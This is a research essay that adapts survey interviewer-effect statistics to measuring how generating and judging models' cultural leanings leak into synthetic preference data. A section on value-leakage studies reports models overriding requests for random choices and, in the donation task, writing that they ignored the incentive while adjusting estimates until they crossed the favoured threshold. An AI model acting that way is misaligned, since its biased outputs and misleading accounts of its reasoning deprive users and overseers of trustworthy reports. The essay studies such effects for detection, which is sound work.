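# Detecting the Generating Model's Cultural Leanings in Synthetic Preference Data with Methods from Interviewer-Effect Research

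## Interviewers, generating models and how far the comparison holds

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked. Developers use these data to train large language models towards the answers they want and so, intentionally or not, towards particular values. Human raters originally chose the better response, but AI models now often write the responses, choose between them, or do both, and they may introduce their own cultural leanings into the data. Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, because people's answers depend partly on who interviews them. Their methods for measuring this effect largely apply to AI-generated data, though the comparison fails in one important respect.

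An invented example shows the problem. A woman of thirty-one writes that a company abroad has offered her the job she trained for, but her widowed father has begun to need help at home and she has no siblings. She asks what she should do. A developer gives this prompt to two AI models and instructs each to write two helpful, honest and considerate responses, then mark the better one. The first model's drafts both start from the move. One suggests hiring a carer and flying home every few months. The other adds that her father would surely not want her to give up her career, and the model marks this one as better. The second model's drafts both start from her father's needs. One suggests asking the employer for a year's delay, and the other suggests turning the offer down and looking for similar work near home. This model marks the draft suggesting a delay as better.

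Both pairs follow the instructions, but a model that learned to imitate thousands of drafts like the first two would treat leaving as normal and care as a matter of logistics. A model that learned from drafts like the second two would do roughly the opposite. The *generator* is the model that writes the responses, and the *judge* is the model that marks the better one. Here, one model does both. The *specification* is the instructions, and the *student* is the model that learns from the resulting data.

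The conflict that divides the two pairs appears in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in a circle so that those on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction, for instance, lies opposite conformity and tradition. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives twelve conflicts from this circle to test language models. Models differ in how they resolve such conflicts. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave six models scenarios in which a local norm and a personal preference called for different actions, and had each model pick one. Mistral almost always followed the norm, DeepSeek and Qwen mostly did, and Llama and GPT chose the preference more often. The researchers treat neither choice as correct. Most of the models were small, and picking between two ready-made options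 is easier than writing advice, so the result makes the two invented generators plausible but doesn't show how much they would differ in a real dataset.

### How preference data are made and used

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, adjusting the student so that it becomes more likely to produce good example responses to prompts. They can then use the marked pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning pushes the student towards high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the student's probability of producing the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the student as the reference.

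The training method affects which leanings the student model picks up. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed the stances of Llama and Qwen models through training and found that supervised fine-tuning mostly set them, while later preference training rarely changed them. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets expressing nearly the same values, which leaves little signal about values in the pairs. When they built pairs with a deliberate gap in values, preference training did change the models' stances. In the opening example, the first generator's drafts both favour leaving. Direct preference optimisation on that pair would mostly teach the student to be more encouraging, whereas fine-tuning on the preferred draft would teach it to favour leaving. A test for generator effects therefore has to cover the values the responses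 express as well as which response was preferred.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides data creation into writing candidate responses, judging them, and converting the judgements into a training signal. Before these steps, an AI model can also write the prompts or play the personas who ask them. Borah and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o invent the personal preferences in their scenarios, such as wanting to eat while the food is hot at an Indian table where guests wait for the host. A model that writes prompts can partly determine the answers before any response exists. A prompt that describes a father as a burden invites different advice from one that describes him as lonely. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), a single model writes prompts for a range of personas, answers them and ranks its own answers.

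More often, several models generate the responses. For *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each of 63,967 prompts, and had GPT-4 score every response. Because the draw was random, all 17 models answered a similar mix of prompts, which allows a fair comparison of the values in their responses. But GPT-4 was the only judge, and it was also one of the 17 generators and wrote most of the short principles that the researchers added to the prompts to vary the responses. Without a second judge for comparison, researchers can't use the dataset alone to separate GPT-4's leanings from the merits of the responses it scored.

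### Bias and variance

An interviewer effect is any influence an interviewer has on survey data. Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, distinguish two types. Interviewer *bias* is a shift that all interviewers cause in the same direction. In one study, for example, respondents claimed higher grades than they had achieved. Interviewer *variance* is the difference between the answers that interviewers with different attitudes and working styles collect from similar people.

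A simple model keeps the two apart. Write the answer that respondent i gives to interviewer j as

yᵢⱼ = tᵢ + B + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where tᵢ is the respondent's true answer, B is the shift common to all interviewers, bⱼ is the further shift peculiar to interviewer j (these average zero across interviewers), and eᵢⱼ is chance. Bias is B, and interviewer variance is the variance of the bⱼ. Now subtract one interviewer's average from another's. If chance decided who interviewed whom, the true answers and the chance errors roughly cancel. The common shift B cancels exactly, and what remains is the difference between the two bⱼ. Comparing interviewers can therefore measure variance, but measuring bias takes an outside record of the truth, such as a university's list of grades. Such records are rare, and for that reason, Ackermann-Piek and colleagues note, most of the research deals with variance.

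The same arithmetic applies to generators. Suppose a specification asks for advice that sides with the parent in half of a set of cases, and three generators do so in 30, 35 and 40 per cent of them. The ten-point spread is a *generator effect*, which we can detect by comparing the three generators with each other. Their average is also 15 points below the target. This shortfall is a *shared leaning*, which we can detect only because the specification states a target.

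### Matching the terms

| In a survey | In synthetic preference data | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Generator | Well, but a survey employs many interviewers and a dataset may have a single generator |
| Questionnaire | Prompt | Well: the wording stays the same whoever delivers it |
| Workload (interviews per interviewer) | Items per generator | Well in form, but the numbers are far larger |
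| Respondent | Specification | Poorly |
| Respondent's true answer | What the specification asks for | Only where the specification settles the matter |

Ackermann-Piek and colleagues advise a ceiling of between 10 and 50 interviews per interviewer, depending on experience and training, whereas the average generator in the dataset of Cui and colleagues wrote about 15,000 responses. Individual shifts also partly average out across many interviewers, but a single generator's own shift bⱼ is added in full to B, and no analysis of that dataset alone can separate the two.

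Synthetic data has no good counterpart to the survey respondent. A respondent has an answer, or at least forms one, and the interviewer is supposed to record it unchanged. A generating model receives the question and also writes the answer, so there is no person whose real opinion it could misreport. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call an AI-generated answer "a model-based approximation of what a person might say". They place surveys without human respondents more or less outside total survey error, the standard framework that sorts a survey's errors by their source.

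The equation no longer has a tᵢ. The natural replacement is the specification, so an item is undistorted if it expresses what the specification requires. But specifications leave some questions open. *Leakage* is therefore narrower than a generator effect. It occurs when a generator's own leaning moves the data away from what the specification requires. Where the specification allows a range of answers, generators can differ within that range without being wrong. The developer still has reason to care, because whoever picks the generator then also picks the values, probably without noticing. The width of the range depends on the kind of data.

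### Data from a written constitution

An AI constitution is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, and Claude uses it to make training data, including conversations, responses that follow the constitution, and rankings of possible responses. Models from the same family can therefore generate the data, judge the responses and be trained on the results.

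Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists, in no particular order, values that the model has to weigh when they conflict. The list includes people's autonomy, individual wellbeing and the protection of vulnerable groups, but not duty to one's parents. Elsewhere Anthropic asks for balanced perspectives and rules out misleading by selective emphasis. In the case of the woman with the job offer, a draft departs from the text if it denies her any right to choose or hides her father's needs to make leaving look easy. If one generator writes such drafts because of its own leaning, that is leakage. An unordered list cannot settle how heavily to weigh the father's frailty against the daughter's career, so a draft's weighting of the two is a legitimate choice.

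Some constitutions don't address the conflict between individual and collective interests. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. One proposal put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won agreement across the two opinion groups that emerged from the voting, so Anthropic and its partner left both out. Developers also don't try to close every gap. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. When such a model generates training data, the student model learns from its judgment in those situations.

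A harder case is a set of items that are each acceptable but form an unacceptable pattern. In the constitution, Anthropic worries that a model which talks with so many people could have an outsized effect by nudging them towards its own views, and it wants to avoid making people's views more alike. A thousand defensible pieces of advice that all favour leaving would conflict with that aim. It is debatable whether this counts as leakage, and it would help a developer to decide before the test how much one-sidedness to accept.

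### Data that simulate a population

A specification can also call for the answers that a particular population would give, such as adults in South Korea. Researchers can survey these people, which restores the true value in the equation and makes bias measurable. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports a check of this sort on simulations of individual people. Simulations built from long interviews still had an accuracy of 0.79 after the researchers dropped 80 survey questions to limit answers simply looked up in the transcript. Simulations built from demographic facts alone reached 0.71.

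Here, leakage means any departure from the population's real answers that comes from the generator. If 60 per cent of the target population would advise the daughter to stay and only 40 per cent of a generator's personas do so, the 20-point gap is an error, even if each answer sounds sensible. Too much agreement among the personas is also an error. Rothschild and colleagues warn that synthetic answers can match the percentages on single questions and still miss the variety among real people. The developer can legitimately choose beforehand which population and year to simulate, and what to do about questions that no survey has asked.

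Even when the specification comes from real benchmarks, it may determine less than it seems to. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) describes a method that labels a shared bank of synthetic responses using only the signs of a population's measured preferences, then trains a version of a model for each population by direct preference optimisation. The trained models reproduced the synthetic labels well for every group. Results on the other checks, including agreement with human survey data, were mixed. Trust carried over in the right direction, but other traits gave weak or conflicting results. A sign gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so the rest depends on the wording of the responses and the associations already in the base model.

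### AI judgements of human-written text

Suppose two advice columnists have answered the daughter, one urging her to go and the other to stay, and an AI model decides which letter is better. The columnists have their own opinions, but a model's leaning can enter only through the judging. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formally defines an AI judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring one response to another differs from the human probability for the same prompt and pair.

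The definition is exact, but it assumes a settled group of humans. In the human part of their study, Borah and colleagues found that people from five countries agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own culture, so even "Indian raters" or "American raters" would not give one standard. If the raters to match are specified, a systematic departure from their choices is leakage. If the specification is only to choose "the better advice", a judge can prefer the first letter without violating it. A narrower instruction makes leakage easier to see. If a judge is told to reward only clarity, it should be indifferent between two equally clear letters, and a steady preference for the one that says "go" would be evidence of leakage.

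Not every consistent preference is cultural, however. Song notes that AI judges, among other faults, tend to favour longer responses and whichever response comes first. If the letters that urge her to stay are also longer, because their writers discuss more of the family, a judge that only rewards length will appear to favour tradition. Using letters of equal length and showing them in both orders would separate a cultural preference from these two biases.

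## What survey research found about interviewers, and how

Survey researchers also had to work out whether a pattern in their data came from the interviewer or from something else, and they took about thirty years to develop a sound method. The sociologist Stuart Rice published an early warning in *Contagious Bias in the Interview* (1929). Several interviewers had asked destitute men in New York why they were poor. One interviewer, who supported banning alcohol, blamed drink far more often than a socialist colleague did, while the socialist more often blamed industrial conditions. The explanations that the two recorded as the men's own differed in the same direction, as if the men had picked up their interviewer's opinion.

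It was impossible to tell from the records alone whether the interviewers had asked leading questions or had written down only the parts of a long story that fitted their views. The comparison was also fair only if both interviewers had met similar men. If the prohibitionist had happened to interview more heavy drinkers, the two sets of records would have differed even with neutral interviewing.

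### Random assignment and correlated errors

In a 1946 paper, the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described a way to make the cases comparable, which he had found while running large crop surveys. He split a sample at random into parts that each covered the same ground, and gave the parts to different field workers. These *interpenetrating* samples should give the same result apart from chance, so any larger difference suggests that the workers affected the results.

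The same idea applies to interviews. Suppose a survey agency randomly divides 1,000 addresses among 20 interviewers, 50 each. Each interviewer then has a random subsample of the whole sample. This is called *interpenetrated assignment*, here with a workload m of 50. Where travel is expensive, researchers can randomise in stages. *Who Guards the Data?*, a registered trial, randomly assigns interviewers to villages, then randomly assigns the respondents in each village to the interviewers working there.

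Random assignment can reveal that interviewers differ, but a survey agency also needs to know how much those differences harm its results. In *Measurement Errors in Censuses and Surveys* (1961), Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad answered that question by imagining a survey repeated many times under the same conditions. A person's answer would vary between repetitions, and the error in each answer is its deviation from that person's average. In the notation of the earlier model, this error is bⱼ + eᵢⱼ, the interviewer's shift plus chance.

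Chance errors are independent of each other, so they largely cancel when the agency averages its n answers. The shift bⱼ is the same in all m interviews by one interviewer and cannot cancel within that workload. Together, the errors add this amount to the variance of the survey's average:

(1/n) × [(σ_b² + σ_e²) + (m − 1)σ_b²]

Here σ_b² is the variance of the interviewers' shifts and σ_e² is the variance of the chance errors. The sum σ_b² + σ_e² is the *simple response variance*, which would remain even if every respondent had a different interviewer. The term (m − 1)σ_b² is the *correlated response variance*, which exists only because respondents share interviewers and grows with the workload.

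### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Separating chance errors from real differences between people takes at least two interviews with the same person. The statistician Leslie Kish avoided this requirement in *Studies of Interviewer Variance for Attitudinal Variables* (1962) by comparing the interviewers' variance with the total variance of the answers, whatever its source. Let σ_w² be the variance among answers given to the same interviewer, which combines real differences with chance. The total is σ² = σ_b² + σ_w², and the *intraclass correlation* is the interviewers' share of it:

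ρ = σ_b² / σ²

If ρ is 0, the interviewer has no effect on the answers. If ρ is 1, each interviewer gets the same answer from everybody, and all the variation lies between interviewers. ρ is also the correlation between two answers collected by the same interviewer, because those answers share only bⱼ.

The effect on a survey's precision follows in a few lines. Take k interviewers with m interviews each, so that n = km. Averaging divides the interviewers' variance by the number of interviewers, but divides the rest by the number of answers:

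Var(ȳ) = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/n = (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/n

Now replace σ_b² with ρσ², and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ²:

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [mρ + 1 − ρ] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

An average of n independent answers would have a variance of σ²/n. Sharing interviewers multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor survey researchers call the *design effect*. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average.

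*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of ρ = 0.02 and m = 50. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so even a correlation this small almost doubles the variance and raises the standard error by about 40 per cent. For the agency with 1,000 interviews, the effective sample size is 505. If half the respondents answer yes to a question, the usual margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points should be about 4.4.

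Each additional interview by the same people adds less to the effective sample size. If the 20 interviewers do 200 interviews each, the agency has 4,000 answers but an effective sample size of only 803. However many interviews they do, the effective size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 1,000 here. This limit depends on the number of interviewers, and for synthetic data it will depend on the number of generators.

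An analyst can estimate ρ from the spread between interviewers. In the example, chance alone would give the 20 interviewers' percentages a standard deviation of about 7 points, which the analyst calculates from the variation within each workload. With ρ = 0.02, the actual standard deviation would be about 10 points. The variance is then 99 squared points, of which chance accounts for 49. The remaining 50 is the interviewers' own variance, and dividing it by the total variance of single answers, 2,500, gives 0.02. The common shift B again cancels out.

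### How large the effects are

Most values of ρ are small. Olson and colleagues report a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Older studies summarised by Yu and Elliott (2024) in *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* found lower values for telephone interviews than for face-to-face ones, probably because call-centre supervisors can monitor interviewers more closely. *The anchoring method*, a paper on surveys that lack random assignment, cites values of around 0.30 for biometric measures, which require the interviewer to do more than ask questions. The table converts these figures into design effects for a workload of 50.

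| Type of measurement | ρ | Design effect at m = 50 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone interviews | 0.0018 to 0.0184 | 1.09 to 1.90 | Yu and Elliott |
| Face-to-face interviews | 0.005 to 0.102 | 1.25 to 6.0 | Yu and Elliott |
| Biometric measures | about 0.30 | about 15.7 | *The anchoring method* |

When each interviewer conducts many interviews, even a low ρ can greatly increase the variance of survey estimates. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System is a huge annual telephone survey of Americans' health. According to *The anchoring method*, a 2015 analysis found that interviewers multiplied the variance of some of the survey's state averages, such as average self-rated health, by ten or more. That may be an overestimate, because the analysis used a simple estimator. The analysis also found no sign that a substantial share of the more than 1,000 papers based on the survey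 had accounted for interviewer effects at all.

Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling-point effects*, suggest that interviewers affect answers most when a topic is unfamiliar or the respondent has no settled answer, because respondents then look to the interviewer for help. This could explain why several early studies found that interviewers influenced opinion questions more than factual ones, while Kish and others found no difference. Respondents may need help with facts too. In the 1950 US census, interviewers affected answers to factual questions that required respondents to calculate or search their memories. Sensitive questions are also vulnerable, since respondents may adjust their answers to what they think the interviewer will approve of.

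Developers often want language models to give advice on unsettled matters of this kind. For example, a respondent cannot look up whether a daughter should leave her father to take a job abroad.

### Who the interviewers are and what they think

Because ρ measures only how much interviewers differ, researchers look for causes by varying one characteristic of the interviewer at a time. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse (1971) analysed a 1968 survey of Black residents of Detroit who were randomly assigned a Black or a white interviewer. The interviewer's race markedly affected answers about militant protest and hostility towards whites, but had little effect on reports of discrimination, living conditions or personal background. Later work found a wider influence. In the 1984 National Black Election Study, answers to over 60 per cent of the attitude questions correlated with the interviewer's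 race.

Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016), in *Who's Asking?*, looked for similar effects in 14 African countries. They collected the ethnic identities of more than 1,100 interviewers for the Afrobarometer, a series of public opinion surveys, and compared answers given to interviewers from the respondent's own ethnic group with answers given to outsiders. Some of the gaps were large:

| Question | Respondents | Interviewer from own group | Interviewer from another group |
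|---|---|---|---|
| Life is better now than under apartheid | White South Africans | 17% | 45% |
| Feels more attached to ethnic group than to nation | Ugandans | 23% | 17% |
| Trusts Kenyans from other ethnic groups | Kenyans | 26% | 35% |

The organisers of these surveys tried to let respondents answer in their home language and to avoid pairing groups with a history of conflict, so they did not assign interviewers at random. In South Africa, 82 per cent of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer, when random assignment would have produced less than 5 per cent. Adida and colleagues therefore modelled how the organisers had assigned interviewers and controlled for region, group and other factors. They also compared interviews that the same interviewer held with members of different groups, which removes the effect of the interviewer's constant characteristics, and most results held.

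The effects were modest on average across all 14 countries, but those between Black and white South Africans were up to ten times as large. The direction also varied. White South Africans judged the president and the governing party more favourably when the interviewer was Black, while Black South Africans judged them less favourably when the interviewer was white.

An experiment in Cairo gives firmer evidence about appearance. Blaydes and Gillum (2013), in *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects*, surveyed about 1,200 women and randomly varied whether the interviewer wore an Islamic headscarf. According to Adida and colleagues, the same interviewers worked both with the headscarf and in secular dress, so differences in skill or manner cannot explain the result. When the interviewer wore a headscarf, Muslim women described themselves as more religious and Coptic Christian women described themselves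 as less religious. Younger, poorer and less educated women changed their answers most.

The simple model gives each interviewer a single shift bⱼ, but here the shift also depends on the respondent. If a researcher pooled the two religious groups, the opposite effects would partly cancel and the headscarf would seem to matter less than it did. Researchers could detect the effect only because whether interviewers wore a headscarf varied. If every interviewer had worn one, the average effect would have become part of B.

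Rice suspected that interviewers' opinions, rather than their appearance, had influenced respondents' answers. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* examines both. Respondents reported greater religiosity to veiled interviewers. Interviewers' own religious attitudes also affected the corresponding attitudes that respondents expressed, and explained a substantial part of the variance between interviewers on several questions. The effect of interviewers' attitudes was no stronger among those who wore a veil. That effect is the closest parallel to a generator's leanings, since a text may reflect the values of the model that wrote it without showing which model that was.

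In *Be Wary of Those Who Ask* (2020), Di Maio and Fiala randomly paired interviewers and respondents in a large experiment in Uganda. They calculated how much of the variation in answers was due to the interviewers, combining the effects of everything about them. Their share was minimal on many questions but could exceed 30 per cent on questions about political preferences, far above the usual values of ρ. An average over the whole questionnaire would have hidden this difference, so a test for interviewer effects has to report results question by question.

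### Separating interviewers from neighbourhoods

In most face-to-face surveys, each interviewer works in one small area where no other interviewer works. Neighbours often have similar incomes, backgrounds and opinions. If the answers from one area resemble each other, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the cause is the neighbourhood or the interviewer.

Schnell and Kreuter separated interviewer effects from neighbourhood effects in a German survey about fear of crime, which should depend heavily on neighbourhood. They chose 160 small areas across the country and had several survey organisations use the same questionnaire in each. Two of the organisations interviewed random samples face to face, each normally with one interviewer per area. The researchers divided each area's addresses at random between the surveys, so two interviewers worked independently in the same neighbourhood.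 The analysis covered 132 areas, 264 interviewers and 2,280 respondents.

The model includes an area effect, which both interviewers in an area share, and a separate effect for each interviewer. If neighbourhoods cause the similarity among answers collected by the same interviewer, a respondent's answers should resemble those collected by the area's other interviewer just as closely. If interviewers cause it, the resemblance should be weaker between the two interviewers' respondents. Across 118 questions, interviewers accounted for an average of 77 per cent of the combined area and interviewer variance.

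The pattern across questions makes this result plausible. Interviewers accounted for at most 13 per cent of the combined variance for home ownership, which clusters by neighbourhood and leaves little to interpretation, but 67 per cent for the distance to the nearest train station, which many people have to guess. Schnell and Kreuter also counted how many of four risky properties each question had: sensitive, non-factual, difficult or open-ended. The interviewers' average share rose from 63 per cent for questions with none of these to 87 per cent for those with three or four.

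A postal survey in the same areas provided another check, because neighbourhood could affect its answers but interviewers could not. Clustering multiplied the standard error by an average of about 1.1 in the postal survey, compared with about 1.4 in the face-to-face surveys. A remaining weakness is that the two interviewers in each area always worked for different organisations, so the model would count any difference between the organisations' methods as a difference between interviewers. However, the overall distributions of answers were similar in the two face-to-face surveys, which suggests that the organisations' methods were not the main cause of the differences between interviewers.

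Distinguishing interviewer effects from the similarity of neighbours matters because the remedies differ. A survey agency can change how interviewers work and how many interviews each of them does, but it can do little about the similarity of neighbours except sample more areas or more people. The same problem would arise in a preference dataset if one generator wrote all the family advice and another wrote all the career advice, because an analyst could not tell differences between the generators from differences between the topics.

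### What reduced interviewer effects

The most common remedy is standardisation, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up unclear answers without suggesting a reply. Schnell and Kreuter note that interviewer effects are strongest where interviewers have some latitude, for example in how they probe or code an answer. Olson and colleagues write that survey organisations differ widely in how they train and monitor standardised interviewers.

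Strict standardisation can also preserve misunderstandings, because interviewers are not allowed to explain a question that the respondent has misunderstood. *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups* (West, 2019) describes an experiment that compared standardised interviewing with conversational interviewing, which allows interviewers to make sure that respondents understand. In each of 15 German areas, two interviewers learned each method. Each of the 60 interviewers received 120 randomly assigned cases. Official employment records supplied true values for some answers.

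Conversational interviewing significantly increased the variance between interviewers on only 5 of 55 items, though critics had expected interviewers to differ more because each would explain things in their own way. On those 5 items, bias fell enough to reduce the total error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the researchers had looked only at variance, they would have preferred the less accurate method on those items.

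Training reduces differences between interviewers but does not eliminate them. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, studied nine household surveys by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that trains and supervises its interviewers in similar ways across countries. Different interviewers questioned a random subset of the households again about things that should not have changed. The original interviewers differed noticeably in how closely their records matched those from the second interviews. The study has no untrained group, so it cannot show how much training reduced the differences.

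Giving each interviewer fewer interviews reduces the loss of precision, even if interviewers influence answers as much as before. With ρ = 0.02, cutting the workload from 50 interviews to 10 lowers the design effect from 1.98 to 1.18 and raises the effective size of a 1,000-person survey from 505 to 847. The agency would have to recruit and train 100 interviewers instead of 20, and any shift in answers common to all 100 would remain.

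Self-completion removes the interviewer, as in the German postal survey. Yu and Elliott mention a version for sensitive questions in which respondents listen to a recording and enter their answers on a computer. Without an interviewer, though, nobody can explain a confusing question, and postal surveys may attract better-educated respondents.

### What matching cannot settle

Agencies can also match interviewers to respondents by ethnicity, sex or religion, which makes interviews more alike in this respect and may put respondents at ease. IDB's *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025) reports that people are more likely to endorse traditional or discriminatory views of gender when a man interviews them. Sending only women to interview women would remove the variation due to the interviewer's sex from those interviews, but it would not show that women tell other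 women what they really believe.

Adida and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows only that the two sets of answers differ. They suspect that most of the distortion occurs when an outsider asks, because respondents then want to present themselves and their group well. But people may also exaggerate their loyalty to the group when one of its members is listening.

A comparison of interview methods in Jordan raises the same problem. In data that Yu and Elliott analysed, people were randomly assigned to face-to-face or telephone interviews. Face to face, 40 per cent gave the favourable answer about freedom of the media, against 59 per cent by telephone. Yu and Elliott think the more critical face-to-face answers could be more honest, given Jordan's authoritarian government. That judgement depends on knowledge of Jordan, because the percentages alone are equally consistent with the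 telephone answers being more honest.

For factual questions, outside records can show which answers are correct, as they did for employment in West's experiment. Without such records, Dillon and colleagues calculate a range for the data's reliability, using different assumptions about whether the first or the second interview is more accurate. The number of people in a household is still a definite fact, whereas Adida and colleagues suggest that an opinion may not exist independently of the social situation in which someone expresses it. If so, 17 and 45 per cent may both be accurate measures of what white South Africans say about life since apartheid, each to a different listener. A survey agency that wants a single figure then has to decide which listener the figure should apply to.

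## Evidence that a generator's values reach the data and the student

A generator's leanings can spread further than an interviewer's influence on survey results, because the generator's responses are used to train a student model, which may then give similar advice to many people. For this to happen, the generator's values have to affect what it writes, and the student has to pick them up from the text. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, often with non-cultural values such as concern for animals or loyalty to a company.

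### Values in tasks that should be neutral

A model's values are easiest to detect in a task where they should make no difference. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) designed several such tasks in *Value Leakage*. They use "value leakage" for cases where a model's values influence its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. This is the same as leakage from a generator if the user's wishes are the specification.

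In one task, a group of friends in Los Angeles cannot agree on a weekend activity and asks a model to pick one of two completely at random. The researchers listed 100 legal activities, from hikes and museum visits to hunting trips and nightclubs. In separate conversations, they asked each model 20 times to score every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). They ran 10,000 random pairings and correlated each activity's average score with how often the model picked it. Random picks would give a correlation near zero, but GPT-5.5's was 0.82.

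Language models are poor at choosing randomly unaided, so the researchers also gave them tools. One tool returned the current time to a millionth of a second, which the models could have used to choose randomly by fixing a simple rule in advance, such as "an even last digit means the first option". GPT-5.5 used the clock every time, yet the correlation only fell to 0.53, because the model often settled on a rule after it had seen the time. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose rules this way. It had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and a night of bottle service at a club at 20.5. In one run it used an even number to mean the mountain, and in another, where that rule would have selected the club, it used a different rule. A simulated coin left less room for this, since heads usually means the first option, and GPT-5.5's correlation dropped to 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and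 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, even without tools.

The models may have been protecting the friends from risky or expensive outings rather than following their own tastes. To check this, Betley and colleagues had the models also score how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. The two sets of scores were so similar that both predicted the choices well. The researchers therefore calculated the partial correlation between the choices and each set of scores, controlling for the other set. The table gives the results for choices made without tools.

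| Model | Stated preference, allowing for user welfare | User welfare, allowing for stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Stated preference explains the choices of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini much better than welfare does. For GPT-5.5 both seem to matter, and for Claude Opus 4.8 welfare explains the choices better. The researchers conclude that stated preference usually fits better, but they cannot rule out welfare. The distinction matters less than it might seem for a developer who needs neutral data, because the friends asked for a random choice, and a model that steers them towards a healthier weekend is still applying its own idea of a good weekend.

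A response can also lean one way without containing a false statement. In another task, a user has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The researchers varied which companies were involved. One frequently cited paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 per cent of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, but in only 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed. On a scale where 100 means a clear argument for leaving the current job, they averaged 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader who checked one of these lists might find nothing wrong with it,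 because the leaning appears only across many lists. A generator that favoured family duty could select and frame its facts in the same way.

Asking a generator whether its values influenced a response is not a reliable check. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate numbers that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so about half the estimates should have fallen on each side. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90 per cent fell on the side that helped the good cause, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.6. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the donation. The Claude models often wrote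 that they were ignoring the donation and giving an honest figure, while revising the figure until it crossed the threshold. The researchers could not tell whether any particular estimate was biased, because an unbiased model would also have landed on the favoured side half the time. The bias is visible only in the distribution of estimates, so a test for generator effects needs many items from each generator.

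In an exploratory experiment in the same study, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If a model generating preference data similarly wrote a more careful draft for the side it favoured, a judge instructed to reward only quality would select that side even if the judge had no leaning of its own.

The results do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude models and selected them partly because they produced an effect. A model may also show little bias because it lacks the value in question. GPT models, for example, showed no bias towards OpenAI in the career task, perhaps because they have no strong preference for the company. None of the tasks involved a conflict such as the one between pursuing a career and caring for a parent, so it is still unclear how strongly cultural values affect generated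 advice.

### Three generators with the same template

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared students trained on text from different generators. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to be more concerned about animals, using invented policy memos, research abstracts and news stories in which concern for animals leads to better results. A template produced the instructions for each document by drawing at random from lists of institutions, subject areas, document types and lines of reasoning. For one comparison, they gave the same template to three generators and trained a copy of Llama on 1,000 documents from each.

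They then tested the students on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate foxes that live in a park. An AI judge passed or failed each answer on criteria such as whether it considered the harm to the animals and offered less harmful options. A student's score is the average over these criteria.

| Generator | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
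| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |

Student scores therefore differed by more than eight points between generators, although the instructions were identical. A generator effect would produce such a difference, but the generators' values need not be the cause. The template told all three to present concern for animals as beneficial, which left little room for their messages to differ, but their documents could still differ in length, variety or persuasiveness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found in other tests that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, and a generator that wrote more convincing appeals would produce a higher-scoring student whatever its own attitude to animals. They suggest that Gemini's broad training in following instructions gave it an advantage over models optimised for reasoning or speed, but they did not test this explanation, which combines quality with values.

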